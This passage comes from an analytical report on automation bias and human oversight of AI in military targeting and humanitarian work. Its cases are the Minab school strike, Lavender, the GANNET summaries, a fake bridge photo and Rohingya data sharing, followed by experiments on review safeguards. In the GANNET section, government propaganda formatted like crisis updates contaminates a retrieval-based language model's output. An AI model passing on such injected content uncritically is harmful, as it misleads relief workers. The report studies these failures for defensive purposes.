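On this second account, the commanders overrode a correct warning from the software, so they did not trust it too much. Both accounts could be true if different people saw different screens, or if staff expected Maven to detect contradictions as well as old dates. But the remedies differ. Staff who wrongly believe the software checks the data need to learn what it does and doesn't check, whereas a commander who has already seen the warning needs time, or a rule that forbids the strike until someone has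 checked.

Warnings are also less effective when they appear on a large share of cases. CNN's sources said that the information on many targets was more than ten years old. If 600 targets on a hypothetical list of 1,000 carried a warning, and ten of those 600 were no longer military, only one warning in 60 would point to a real mistake. An officer in a hurry might come to treat all of them as routine. Yet a team of 15 analysts could check all 600 in ten hours, spending 15 minutes on each.

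Analysts did update some records before the war, starting with what they called top-tier targets. These were mostly mobile or seemed most dangerous to US forces, such as missile sites and aircraft. This order made sense for protecting American troops, and a missile launcher's recorded position can go out of date within hours. But a building's use can change completely while its coordinates remain correct, so its record can be outdated even when it seems safe to leave for later.

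The military also has a separate, optional vetting procedure that checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable that a commander would skip it for strikes on the first day of a campaign, according to The Decoder. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used this procedure. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that no member of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, which had lost most of their staff, reviewed the site.

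### Who found the error

The analyst had spotted the changes at the site seven years before the strike. Outsiders could also have found the school, which had a website and was active on social media, according to a Reuters investigation cited by Military Times. Nobody connected this public information to the target record in time.

According to the unnamed sources, some Pentagon staff knew within hours of the strike that the US was responsible, and officials knew within days how the mistake had happened. Outside investigators worked from physical evidence. Amnesty International UK reported that guided weapons had struck the school directly, as well as 12 structures in the adjacent compound. The UN mission later concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the base. This finding is relevant to data errors because a stray missile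 could have hit the school even if every record had been correct.

The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and said the failure to verify the target went beyond negligence. Its report is not legally binding. The US State Department rejected the findings and said the UN Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, was biased.

The Pentagon announced a formal investigation in March and appointed a general from outside Central Command to lead it. He submitted his report in April, according to one person familiar with the matter. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, told members of Congress that the impact was linked to an American attack, ABC Color reports. But in July, President Trump said that nobody might ever be able to say what had happened. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November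 midterms* later reported that senior officials meant to delay publication until after the elections. On 27 November, ABC Color reported that the Pentagon had still not disclosed its conclusions.

### Human analysts, AI and speed

Less than three weeks after the strike, when many people suspected AI, Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts for missing changes in satellite images and publicly available information about the school, or for failing to enter it in the database. Albergotti thinks AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can take in far more information than the current human-run system, and that an internet search might have prevented the disaster.

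Later reports support the first half of this argument. The record was out of date because people had not corrected it, and it would have been dangerous even in a war fought without AI. The Decoder notes that some of the military's target data for Syria in the mid-2010s were already 10 or 20 years old. The second half is harder to accept. AI could plausibly have noticed the school, but Albergotti's article describes no test in which a system was given the records as they stood before the strike. His article also came out before the officials described staff who had expected Maven to do this job.

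Critics say AI has made targeting too fast for people to verify. In *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, Hehir (2026) accepts that most of the blame for Minab has fallen on human error, but sees the strike as evidence that acting quickly on faulty intelligence is dangerous. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds.

Reviewers could have spent more than 86 seconds on each target, because many people can check targets at once and can start before the war. If each check took 30 minutes, 50 analysts could check 1,000 targets in ten hours. Software that cuts list-making from hours to minutes could have freed some of that time. According to officials at the inquiry, the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming attack shortened the schedule. AI made such a schedule possible, but political and military leaders decided how to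 use the time it saved.

Speed also affects how much harm an old database can do. If 1 per cent of its entries are wrong, striking 100 of them at random will hit one wrong target on average, and striking 1,000 will hit ten, even if reviewers are just as careful. Albergotti concedes a similar point when he warns that automation could, in the worst case, make deadly errors at scale. So those who blame the records and those who blame the speed may both be right.

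Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, also took a position between the two. He told Albergotti that there was a risk of relying too much on machine outputs and cutting human review short. But according to The Decoder, he also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that targeting had declined as a career while the military focused on counterterrorism. In 2017 he could barely find people to fill targeting jobs.

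### Using AI to repair the records

Some targeting experts conclude that the military needs more AI. The Decoder describes a proposal to automatically compare target records with public services such as Google Maps and send any anomalies to a person. Palantir has since added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the new functions had already caught some. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, Central Command has also tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence.

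The proposal has advantages, because software can search thousands of records every night and people cannot. Suppose a database has 3,000 entries, 30 of them wrong. A program that detects 80 per cent of the wrong entries and mistakenly flags 10 per cent of the others would produce 321 warnings, 24 of them correct, and miss six wrong entries. If each check takes 15 minutes, analysts would need about 80 hours to investigate the warnings, compared with 750 hours to check every entry.

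Whether this would have saved the school depends on which account of the reviewers is right. If nobody saw a warning, an automatic search could have supplied one. If commanders saw warnings and approved the target anyway, they might have disregarded another. Passing on the 2019 remark required only a connection between two databases or a colleague to copy it across, not AI.

Public maps also have gaps. The audit by Gevaert, Buunk and van den Homberg found that global building datasets left out buildings, and left out more in some kinds of area than in others. If a village school appeared on no map, an automatic comparison would flag no anomaly. A reviewer who took this as proof that the site was military would be worse off than one who knew that nobody had checked.

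Image-recognition software adds another risk. According to Military Times, a US Air Force general said in 2021 that an experimental targeting system was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions but reported 90 per cent confidence. Military Times also cites Pentagon data published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. These figures are old, and recognising an object is a different task from comparing a record with a map. But they are a reason for the military to test new checking software on sites whose true use it knows. The test should include many ordinary sites besides Minab, because the engineers already know the answer for Minab.

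### Lavender and the choice of a threshold

Israel's army has used a system called Lavender in Gaza to search large databases of suspected combatants and recommend targets. Much less is publicly known about its data than about the Minab record, and the best-known claim about its reviewers is disputed.

According to early reports, operators had only seconds to decide on each recommendation, and Hehir repeated in 2026 that operators in Gaza spent "mere seconds" on verification. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by Dwoskin (2024), consider the early account of Lavender likely incorrect. They think the important factor was the confidence level commanders required before accepting a target, which was part of Israel's rules of engagement. They give this explanation in a footnote and say the controversy is beyond their paper's scope, so it should not count as a full investigation.

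The level of confidence required can matter as much as the time spent on review. In a hypothetical example, software scores the people in a database by how likely they are to be fighters, and commanders choose the cut-off score.

| Cut-off | People listed | Fighters | Civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 200 | 190 | 10 |
| Low | 600 | 450 | 150 |

Lowering the cut-off raises the share of civilians on the list from 5 to 25 per cent, even with the same software and data. It also gives reviewers three times as many names to check, which can create the hurry described in the early reports. The two explanations of Lavender can therefore both be true, but they differ on who is responsible. A reviewer who approves a name in seconds may be showing automation bias, whereas a commander who knowingly accepts a list on which a quarter of the names are wrong has decided how much harm is acceptable.

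To tell which explanation fits, an investigator would need to know the score cut-off in force on a given day, how long each reviewer spent, and what an independent inquiry found about who the targets were. If reviewers worked only from the database that produced the score, even a long review might have added little, because a false link to an armed group that raised a person's score would also make that person look suspicious to the reviewer.

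### How investigators come to choose their cases

Investigators examined the Minab strike because it killed more than a hundred children, the building appears in commercial satellite images, and there was evidence of the school online. If the missiles had hit an empty warehouse that the Revolutionary Guard had sold years earlier, the record would have been just as wrong, but few people outside the military would have heard about the error. Investigated cases therefore leave out many harmless errors, and probably some deadly ones in places journalists cannot reach.

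The case reports also leave out successes. On the same day, reviewers may have removed other schools from the list in time, and many old labels were presumably still correct. Maven's new functions have also reportedly caught anomalies, but nobody has published how many, or how many wrong entries the software missed.

Even a well-known failure may not involve bad records. The UN mission found that a US strike the same day on a sports complex in Lamerd killed 22 civilians, although Central Command has denied carrying it out. Published accounts do not trace that strike to an old database entry or to software, so it cannot be counted as another case like Minab. Cases can also show the reverse of overreliance, as when the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. Kahn and colleagues recall that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner,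 but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

A collection of failures can reveal how often old records turn up among failures. A planner who has to decide whether to trust an old record needs a different number, the chance that a decision based on it will be wrong. The two are related by

P(failure | old record) = P(old record | failure) × P(failure) / P(old record)

Suppose investigators find that 80 per cent of failed decisions relied on old records, and suppose 1 per cent of all decisions fail. If only 10 per cent of records are old, decisions based on them fail 8 per cent of the time, and replacing those records is urgent. If 80 per cent of records are old, decisions based on them fail 1 per cent of the time, the same as decisions overall, so a record's age does not help planners predict failure. Case reports provide only the share of failures that involved old records.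 To estimate the share of all records that are old and the overall failure rate, researchers would need the Pentagon to disclose how many targets on its first-day list had outdated records and how many of its strikes hit something other than what the record described.

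## Case reports: false information and surveillance in crisis data

The label on the school in Minab was once correct, but other crisis data are false from the start, sometimes because someone wants to deceive relief workers. Accurate data can also do harm if a hostile government or armed group uses them to find the people described.

### Propaganda and mix-ups in GANNET's summaries

GANNET SituationHub, a tool from Data Friendly Space (DFS), summarises crisis reports for relief workers. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question. A language model then writes an answer from those passages instead of relying only on its training data.

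A summary can therefore match its sources and still be wrong. Mahanta and Johnson's *Beyond the algorithm* reports that after a magnitude 7.7 earthquake struck Myanmar in March 2025, GANNET automatically took in government propaganda worded and laid out like ordinary crisis updates. The tool could not tell the two apart, and the propaganda reached its analytical output before the Myanmar Information Management Unit (MIMU), a United Nations team that supplies maps and data on the country, flagged it during a manual review. DFS staff then excluded it.

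Myanmar's military government had an interest in how relief agencies saw the disaster. It appealed for foreign help on the second day but continued air strikes, according to the Humanitarian Practice Network's *When the ground shakes in a fractured state*. Repetition can make official claims more convincing. If a ministry announces that a road is open and nine news sites reprint the announcement, a summary may cite ten sources for a claim that only the ministry made.

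MIMU used some of the same kinds of sources. UNDP's *Hours after the Myanmar quake* reports that the team drew its first maps of likely damage from social media and news sites, before formal assessments. MIMU's advantage was probably that its team knew the country. Mahanta and Johnson say that analysts who know Myanmar are better at judging sources and recognising politically charged language.

They also describe other faults.

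| Fault | Who found it | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda in the Myanmar material | MIMU, in a manual review | DFS excluded it from the output |
| A citation to a UNICEF appeal document, with information from a similar report on Cameroon | Not stated | Analysts refer such errors to the technical team |
| Gaza and the West Bank merged into one area | Not stated | DFS reconfigured the tool to work by governorate, a smaller administrative unit |
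| Wording from regional media that did not suit humanitarian analysis | Not stated | Analysts edited the text, and the technical team changed the prompts and sources |

A tagging error caused the Cameroon mix-up. A planner who saw the UNICEF reference would have had good reason to trust the information and would have found the error only by opening the document. The merging of Gaza and the West Bank was harder to spot because each fact in the summary could be correct, as with the combined figures for the valley and the hill town in District B. Mahanta and Johnson say the merger hid how severe conditions were in Gaza and misrepresented needs in the West Bank.

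Some omissions were deliberate. The tool's output on the Palestinian territories leaves out the names of specific organisations under a policy meant to protect staff and preserve access for aid. According to the article, this makes the descriptions less accurate. A reader who doesn't know about the policy could wrongly conclude that nobody knows who was responsible for an event.

All of this comes from DFS, the tool's developer. DFS is open about its failures, but the article does not say how many summaries contained propaganda, how long they were available, or whether anyone acted on them. It discusses harm to relief decisions only as a possibility. The article also says that people select every source, so it is unclear how the propaganda got in. Perhaps staff choose the outlets and the software then collects whatever they publish.

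Mahanta and Johnson conclude that combining people and software works, but their evidence consists of errors that people caught. An outside reviewer could estimate how many errors people missed by tracing 200 random statements from published summaries back to their sources. If six were wrong, the true error rate would probably be between 1 and 6 per cent. This check would catch the Cameroon mix-up but not the propaganda, because a faithful summary of propaganda matches its source. To catch propaganda, somebody would have to compare the source with what actually happened.

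After the same earthquake, Copernicus, the European Union's Earth observation programme, published a map of a village near Mandalay covered in red dots for destroyed buildings, and attributed the destruction to the earthquake. EBU Spotlight's *Copernicus map of damage in Myanmar village after earthquake raises questions* challenged that explanation. In a country at war, a map can correctly identify destroyed buildings but give the wrong cause, so an agency that uses it to measure earthquake damage would also count destruction from the fighting.

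### A fake picture of a damaged bridge

In December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook part of north-west England. A picture that seemed to show major damage to the Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster then spread on social media. Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's rail infrastructure, stopped trains across the bridge for about an hour and a half while staff inspected it, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025). The bridge was intact, but the check delayed 32 passenger and freight services. Network Rail complained that the incident had cost taxpayers money, without giving a figure, and created extra work for its frontline teams.

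An algorithm may have made the picture, but none of the published accounts mentions an algorithm that recommended stopping the trains. *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025), by the law firm CMS, noted later that month that people suspected AI but nobody had verified the picture's source, and that no formal investigation had begun.

OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Bridge Collapse Image Disrupts UK Rail Services* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, counts the case as an AI incident because an AI system was involved in making the image. According to the entry's summary, which is labelled "AI generated", Network Rail mistook the picture for real. In a parliamentary answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025), the rail minister, Lord Hendy, said instead that Network Rail had treated the picture like any unconfirmed report, such as a phone call from the public.

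If the minister is right, staff did not rely on the picture too much. They stopped the trains because it might have been true, which is sensible when the possible harm is large enough. Stopping is worthwhile if

P(damage is real) > cost of stopping / cost of running trains over a damaged bridge

Suppose, using invented figures, that stopping the trains costs £50,000 and failing to stop them when a bridge really is damaged costs £100 million. Stopping is then worthwhile if more than one in 2,000 reports of damage is true. If one in 500 is true, Network Rail should stop the trains every time. But if hoaxes increase the number of reports tenfold, only one in 5,000 is true, and stopping for every report costs more than it saves, even though the bridges are as dangerous as before. Fakes that are easy to make can therefore do lasting harm by making genuine warnings less useful.

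Quick checks can restore some of that value. If camera checks could rule out 95 per cent of the false reports within minutes, and no true ones, about one in 250 of the remaining reports would be true, and stopping trains would again be worthwhile. Lord Hendy said Network Rail already uses cameras, drivers' reports and structural sensors to check reports while it slows or stops trains. A relief office in Myanmar had fewer ways to check reports because the earthquake had damaged roads and communication networks.

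### Rohingya refugees' data

The relief workers interviewed by Behl and colleagues worried about surveillance but gave no documented case. Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021) describes one. The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim people whom Myanmar effectively denies citizenship, and more than 800,000 have fled or been driven into Bangladesh since 2016. In 2018, Bangladesh and the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, began jointly registering them. UNHCR collected fingerprints, iris scans, photographs and family details, and shared much of this with Bangladesh. Refugees received a "Smart Card", which they needed for food, health care and other services.

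Between 2018 and 2021, Bangladesh gave Myanmar at least 830,000 names, with biometric and other data, so that Myanmar could decide who was eligible to return. UNHCR said it had no role in drawing up the lists, but confirmed that the data in lists from 2019 onwards came from the joint registration. Under its global guidelines, UNHCR should not share information about individual cases with the country a refugee has fled.

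The two organisations disagree about consent. Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees, and 23 said staff had told them to register for the card and had not mentioned sharing data with Myanmar. One of them later found that someone had ticked "yes" to data sharing on his receipt without asking him. The receipt was in English, which only three of the 24 could read. The 24th refugee said staff had asked him, but he didn't think he could refuse and still get the card.

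UNHCR's *News comment* (2021) replied that staff had asked every family a separate question about Myanmar, confirmed each answer at least twice and counselled people in their own languages. It said that families who refused had still received the same services. UNHCR told Human Rights Watch that the vast majority had consented, but did not say how many had refused. It also acknowledged that a more thorough explanation might have helped in some cases.

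The interviews are strong evidence that the consent process failed some people, but they can't show how many because the group was far from typical. Twenty-one of the 24 interviewees were on lists of people Myanmar had accepted for return, compared with only about 5 per cent of the submitted names at the time. The number of submitted names can't show how many people the process failed either. Bangladesh hosted about 880,000 Rohingya refugees, so if the figures are comparable, at most 6 per cent were missing from the submitted lists. Refusals would be that rare if nearly everyone wanted to share their data, or if people didn't know they could refuse.

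By 2021, Bangladesh had not forced anyone in the camps to return, and UNHCR said its monitoring had found no harm to refugees. But all 21 people who learned that Myanmar had accepted them went into hiding in other camps. Fear of surveillance can make data less accurate. If a register still showed these people's old shelters, a tool that used it could have sent their rations to the wrong camp.

Myanmar has continued to process the names. It had accepted about 42,000 people by early 2021 and 180,000 by April 2025, according to BSS's *Myanmar starts confirming Rohingyas' eligibility for return with first list of 180,000* (2025). The Straits Times' *Myanmar confirms nearly 309,000 Rohingya in Bangladesh, says security issues delaying repatriation* reports that Myanmar had verified 308,797 of 828,824 people as former residents of Rakhine State by 31 July 2026. Myanmar says that nobody returned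 under the 2018 and 2019 arrangements and that returns must now wait for better security.

Myanmar's government has also labelled 4,241 people on the lists as involved in terrorist activities. One man told Human Rights Watch in 2021 that he was on a Myanmar list of suspected members of an armed group but had also been cleared for return, which he feared was a trap. People with this label have little chance of contesting it because they fled the government that accuses them.

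### When data serve a new purpose

The Rohingya register has also harmed people who are not refugees. In 2017, Mostak Mia, a Bangladeshi labourer, took three refugee families into his home and registered his own family for relief along with them. Bangladesh has since linked the Rohingya database to its national identity system. When Mia's son Mizanur, now 21, gave his fingerprints for a passport, the system found him in the refugee database and officials turned him away, although his identity papers were in order. Prothom Alo's *Bangladeshi Mizanur faces passport complications after registering at refugee camp for relief* quotes a local councillor who knows of at least 30 similar cases in his ward.

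The fingerprints correctly matched Mizanur to a record of his family registering for relief when he was about 12, but the passport office used that record as a proxy for nationality. An official told the newspaper that such registrations are illegal and that the authorities will check each application. The family received aid for nine years through the registration, which for now is preventing Mizanur from getting a passport.

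A change of government can also make existing data dangerous to the people it describes. When the Taliban took power in Afghanistan in August 2021, they gained control of biometric systems that the previous government and its foreign backers had built. A record once used to confirm a soldier's right to his pay could now identify him as a former enemy, and he could not change his fingerprints. The one Rohingya refugee who recalled being asked for consent had a similar worry. He had assumed that Myanmar would receive the data only when people could return safely, and he was more afraid of sharing it after the military coup of February 2021.

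Aid agencies and armed forces may also use the same supplier. In 2019, the World Food Programme (WFP) announced a partnership with Palantir, whose Maven software the US military uses. After critics objected, WFP said Palantir would not have access to data identifying the people the agency helps. This protects individuals better than it protects groups, because a sudden rise in the tonnage delivered to a particular valley can still reveal that displaced families have arrived there, even if the records contain no names.

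Haas names Palantir as one of the partners that may also serve clients outside humanitarian work, and warns that data collected for aid could be used for military or surveillance purposes. She describes a risk and does not allege that WFP's data were misused. According to Coppi, technology companies are replacing commitments to human rights with sales pitches to the defence sector, and their human rights teams are shrinking. Aid agencies should therefore recheck a supplier's assurances periodically instead of relying on those given at the start of the partnership.

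### The conflict between coverage and privacy

People missing from the data may get less aid, as District B did in the flood example. Registering every family would correct the count. UNHCR says registration also helps staff identify people with specific needs and reunite families. For the Rohingya, most of whom have no papers proving they come from Myanmar, a record of their former home may also support a right to return. Even Human Rights Watch accepts that agencies need to collect and share some data.

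The argument for collecting less data is that people who need food are in no position to refuse and may answer any question asked at registration. They also bear most of the harm if the agency misjudges who will hold their answers in ten years. Humanitarian organisations are generally bound by *data minimisation*, the principle of collecting no more personal data than a task requires. Haas warns that a crisis can make further collection seem justified even when it exposes people to additional harm.

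Part of this conflict disappears when an agency considers what each task requires.

| Question | Data needed |
|---|---|
| How much food does a district need? | An estimated number of households, without names |
| Which households qualify? | A few facts about each household |
| Has a household already collected this month's ration? | A card or token number |
| Can a family show that it came from a certain village in Myanmar? | Names, relatives and place of origin |

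The Rohingya registration collected the data for the last question along with the data people had to provide to get aid. Human Rights Watch recommends collecting the two separately, ideally with a strict barrier between the databases. It also recommends that independently supervised teams assess the risks before an agency collects sensitive data, and that people be able to withdraw their consent. Withdrawing consent would offer little protection once another government has a copy of the data.

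Aggregated data are often enough for the first question. If surveyors visit n randomly chosen households and find that a share p needs food, the margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a survey covers 400 households and half are in need, the margin of error is about five percentage points, whether the district has 5,000 households or 500,000. Surveyors don't need to keep any names, but they have to reach the area and choose households fairly, which is difficult if the building map leaves out villages.

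Totals can still expose small groups. If a table shows that one family from a minority lives in a village, a neighbour can identify the family. To prevent this, an agency might hide every count below ten. But if 30 remote hamlets each have eight households in need, this rule hides 240 households, and other software that uses the data may treat the blanks as zeros. Merging the hamlets into a larger area keeps the total but conceals where the need is, as GANNET did with Gaza and the West Bank. More detailed data help agencies direct aid but also make people easier to find, so no level of detail is best for both aid and privacy. Haas recommends risk assessments even for anonymised or aggregated data.

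Data minimisation can also make bias harder to detect. Coston and colleagues could measure the gaps in phone data only because North Carolina's records included voters' age and race. An agency that never asks about ethnicity cannot tell from its own files whether its tool excludes a minority. It could instead ask in a small, anonymous survey and keep the answers out of the register, though in some places even asking may put people at risk.

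Non-digital routes to aid address both concerns. Staff at a desk at the distribution point could give food to people who have no phone, don't appear on the list or don't want to give their fingerprints. If people know they can get the same ration there, they can refuse to share their data without going hungry. Staff could count visitors without recording who they are. A sudden increase would suggest that the list has a gap, although some visitors might already be on it.

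These routes have weaknesses too. People may collect twice, local leaders may favour relatives when vouching for families, and those who are ill or live far away may not reach the desk. Paper records aren't necessarily private either, since the data Bangladesh sent to Myanmar included non-digital thumbprint images. A desk protects people who fear surveillance only if it doesn't keep its own list.

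## Tests of safeguards: what makes human review work better

A desk at the distribution point helps people get around a faulty list. Other safeguards are meant to catch the fault earlier, when a planner or officer reviews the tool's recommendation. Researchers have tested some of these safeguards, but none of the experiments described here took place during a disaster or a war.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

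Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested "cognitive forcing functions", design features that push people to think analytically. One example is requiring reviewers to record their own decision before they see the tool's advice, so they can't simply adopt it. These features reduced overreliance significantly more than explanations of the advice did.

The study also found that people tended to like and trust the designs less when they performed better with them. An office that lets staff choose their favourite review screen may therefore pick a less effective one. People who enjoy demanding thought benefited more than others, so the people who most need the method may benefit least from it.

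A recorded first answer also lets an office count how often wrong advice changed a right answer. But the method doesn't prevent such switches. Everyone in the West Point experiment answered first, and some still changed to the wrong answer. Answering first also doesn't supply new information if the planner has read the same reports that were fed into the tool.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection watchdog for the EU's own institutions, suggests having reviewers make their own decision before seeing the tool's output only when the task is not time-sensitive. This rules out using the approach for an emergency call, but not for a weekly supply plan.

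### Explanations

An explanation shows the reviewer why the tool reached its result, for example that a household scored as poor because it rarely uses its phone. Experiments have had mixed results on whether this helps. In a 2021 experiment described by the EDPS, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. Bansal and colleagues (2021) also found that explanations can increase overreliance, but Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that they can reduce it when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and people have something to gain from being right.

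These results may differ because some explanations make the advice easier to check than others do. A planner can check the statement "the bridge at kilometre 12 is open" with one phone call. She has no similar way to check that rainfall contributed 40 per cent of a score, even though the statement sounds informative. In the 2026 experiment with several types of input, explanations combined with a breakdown of the advice raised compliance but not error detection.

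Explanations also describe the data a tool has, so they can easily leave out what is missing. A list of the actual inputs would sometimes be more useful. At the Allegheny County hotline, it would have shown call workers the false zeros behind the wrong scores. In District B, though, the list would have contained 300 genuine reports, and reviewers would have seen nothing obviously wrong.

### Uncertainty displays

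A tool can show its confidence level or give a range instead of a single figure. Ibrahim and colleagues report that such indicators affect how much people overrely on AI, but that reliable ones are harder to compute for language models than for older predictive models. Jovchevski and colleagues, drawing on Parasuraman and Manzey, note that automation bias tends to increase when a tool recommends a specific action instead of supporting the user's analysis, and when users get no information about its confidence in each case.

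A narrow range can still mislead. If software treated District B's reports as an ordinary random count, it might display "300, give or take 34", even though 2,000 households are in need. That range accounts for chance variation in the number of reports but not for the broken phone masts. The planner would get a better warning from a plain coverage figure, such as "3 of 20 villages have reported", which needs no statistics.

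Confidence scores also need testing against how often the system is right. An overconfident score, like the one from the experimental US targeting system, can leave a careful officer worse informed than having no score would.

### Training

The EDPS recommends that training include examples of the system's failures and practice in responding to them. It cites research in which direct exposure to failures reduced automation bias. A general warning is less effective. The students in the flight-simulator experiment were given one but still followed most of the aid's wrong recommendations.

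Professional experience is no substitute for safeguards. In a 2023 experiment that the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their level of experience.

Relief office staff might benefit from practicing on old cases in which a district's reports had stopped arriving. They would see that week's dashboard and then learn what surveyors found. This trains them to notice missing reports, which examples of wrong figures don't, but it can't prepare them for a type of failure that nobody has recorded yet.

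### Planted errors and second reviewers

Threat Image Projection software inserts fake images of guns or bombs into airport X-ray scans at unpredictable times and immediately tells screeners whether they caught or missed them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends this kind of exercise for human reviewers because attention fades when real errors are rare.

An office can also use planted errors to measure how well its reviewers catch mistakes. Suppose it adds four wrong recommendations to the 200 a reviewer checks each day. After 25 working days she has seen 100 of them. If she caught 14, her true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 7 and 21 per cent. The office can estimate this without verifying cases in the field because it planted the errors itself.

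The planted errors must resemble real ones, however. A delivery of 9,000 tonnes to a hamlet is so easy to spot that the test would overstate the reviewer's skill. To test for omission errors, the office could remove one district's reports from a practice dashboard and see whether anyone asks about that district. If the office planted errors in live work, it would also need a reliable way to withdraw them before a truck leaves. A military would have to keep invented targets out of the real system altogether.

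A second reviewer is another common safeguard. The EDPS distinguishes reviewing in sequence, where the second person sees the first one's decision, from reviewing in parallel, where neither sees the other's. If one reviewer catches 1.4 of ten errors, as in the theory section's example, two would catch 2.6 between them if their chances of catching each error were independent, but still only 1.4 if the second always agreed with the first. Pairs in the later flight-simulator experiment did no better than individuals, which suggests that having two people watch the same screen achieves little by itself.

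### Time, and review scaled to the stakes

All of this takes time from a reviewer who has 200 cases and eight hours. The times per case in the table are invented.

| Safeguard | Extra staff time per day |
|---|---|
| Four planted errors, 144 seconds each | 10 minutes |
| Coverage figure, 5 seconds per case | 17 minutes |
| Explanation, 30 seconds per case | 100 minutes |
| Deciding first on 20 cases, 5 minutes each | 100 minutes |
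| Second reviewer for every case | 8 hours |
| Deciding first on every case, 5 minutes each | almost 17 hours |

No office could apply the whole list to every case, so it has to choose where to use the slow methods. Data Friendly Space does this with GANNET's summaries. According to Mahanta and Johnson, low-stakes background material may get only a check for obvious errors, while output that directly informs policy or resource allocation gets a deeper review. Analysts also review output with the technical team before publication, and often with local responders. Mahanta and Johnson describe this practice but report no test of it.

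In the example, a reviewer could fill the same eight hours by spending 12 minutes on each of the 20 most important cases and 80 seconds on each of the other 180. The difficulty is choosing the 20. If the office ranks cases by the tool's own estimate of need, District B, with 300 reports, looks half as urgent as District A, with 600, and gets the shorter review. The ranking should use something the fault can't affect, such as the district's population before the flood, or give priority to places with the fewest recent reports.

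Random samples can catch what such a ranking misses. The EDPS recommends samples that represent different groups, with more checks where risk is high or the system's confidence is low. It also warns that sampling usually finds errors only after they have taken effect. That delay is tolerable for a monthly ration, which an agency can correct the next month, but not for a missile strike.

### An experiment on discrimination

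People who review automated decisions also have biases and loyalties. Gaudeul and colleagues (2025), at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, studied whether human overseers correct discrimination by AI in hiring and lending. The EDPS reports that they ran experiments with 1,400 professionals and held interviews and workshops. Some participants decided without AI, while others received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias or from one that was not.

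The participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, whether or not anyone had stated those interests. So the overseers did not reliably filter out discrimination, and their loyalty to the company could have added to it.

A hypothetical example shows why such effects are hard to measure. Suppose 100 qualified people from a minority and 100 from the majority apply for loans. The AI wrongly rejects 20 of the minority applicants and none of the others, and an overseer reverses 10 per cent of its recommendations at random. She approves two of the 20 but wrongly rejects eight other minority applicants and ten from the majority. The gap between the groups falls from 20 to 16, which looks like progress, but more qualified people in both groups are rejected than before.

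Hiring and lending differ greatly from flood response, but aid staff also have an employer with interests, such as meeting a donor's deadline or avoiding reports of fraud. If the result also holds in aid work, the choice of tool will affect fairness more than the instruction to oversee it.

### What EU law asks of human oversight

The EU's AI Act is the main law that addresses automation bias directly. Article 14 requires companies that develop high-risk systems, called providers, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 14(4)(b) also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias. The Act names no other, although overseers may also be prone to algorithm aversion.

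The Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that evaluates or classifies emergency calls, sets priorities for dispatching emergency services, or triages emergency patients. A system like Copenhagen's cardiac-arrest alert could therefore fall under Article 14. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover software that only recommends targets for an army. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, and some to August 2028.

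Laux and Ruschemeier see a mismatch because the provider has the duty to enable awareness of the bias, but the bias appears at the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence. But even if a provider puts a clear warning on the screen, a dispatch centre could still give each call-taker too many calls to act on it.

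They also expect enforcement to be difficult. To show that an overseer was biased, a regulator would often need to know the right decision, which in many cases nobody knows. They propose that the technical standards now being prepared refer to current research on automation bias, and they ask whether the law should regulate the bias itself instead of only requiring awareness of it. The flight-simulator results suggest that awareness may not be enough, since the students knew that the aid could fail.

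The EDPS uses a more demanding list of conditions from Sterz and colleagues (2024). Overseers need a means of intervening, the relevant information, the freedom to override, and intentions that fit the role. Awareness of bias alone satisfies none of these. In Poland, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three groups to decide how much support they received. Advisers could formally override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. The advisers therefore had a formal means of intervening but lacked much of the information and freedom they needed to use it.

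The debate over military systems is largely political. In September, witnesses told the US Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### Green's critique and the reply

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that oversight rules can do harm. They can make a faulty tool look legitimate by suggesting that a person will catch its errors, and then shift the blame to that person when she doesn't.

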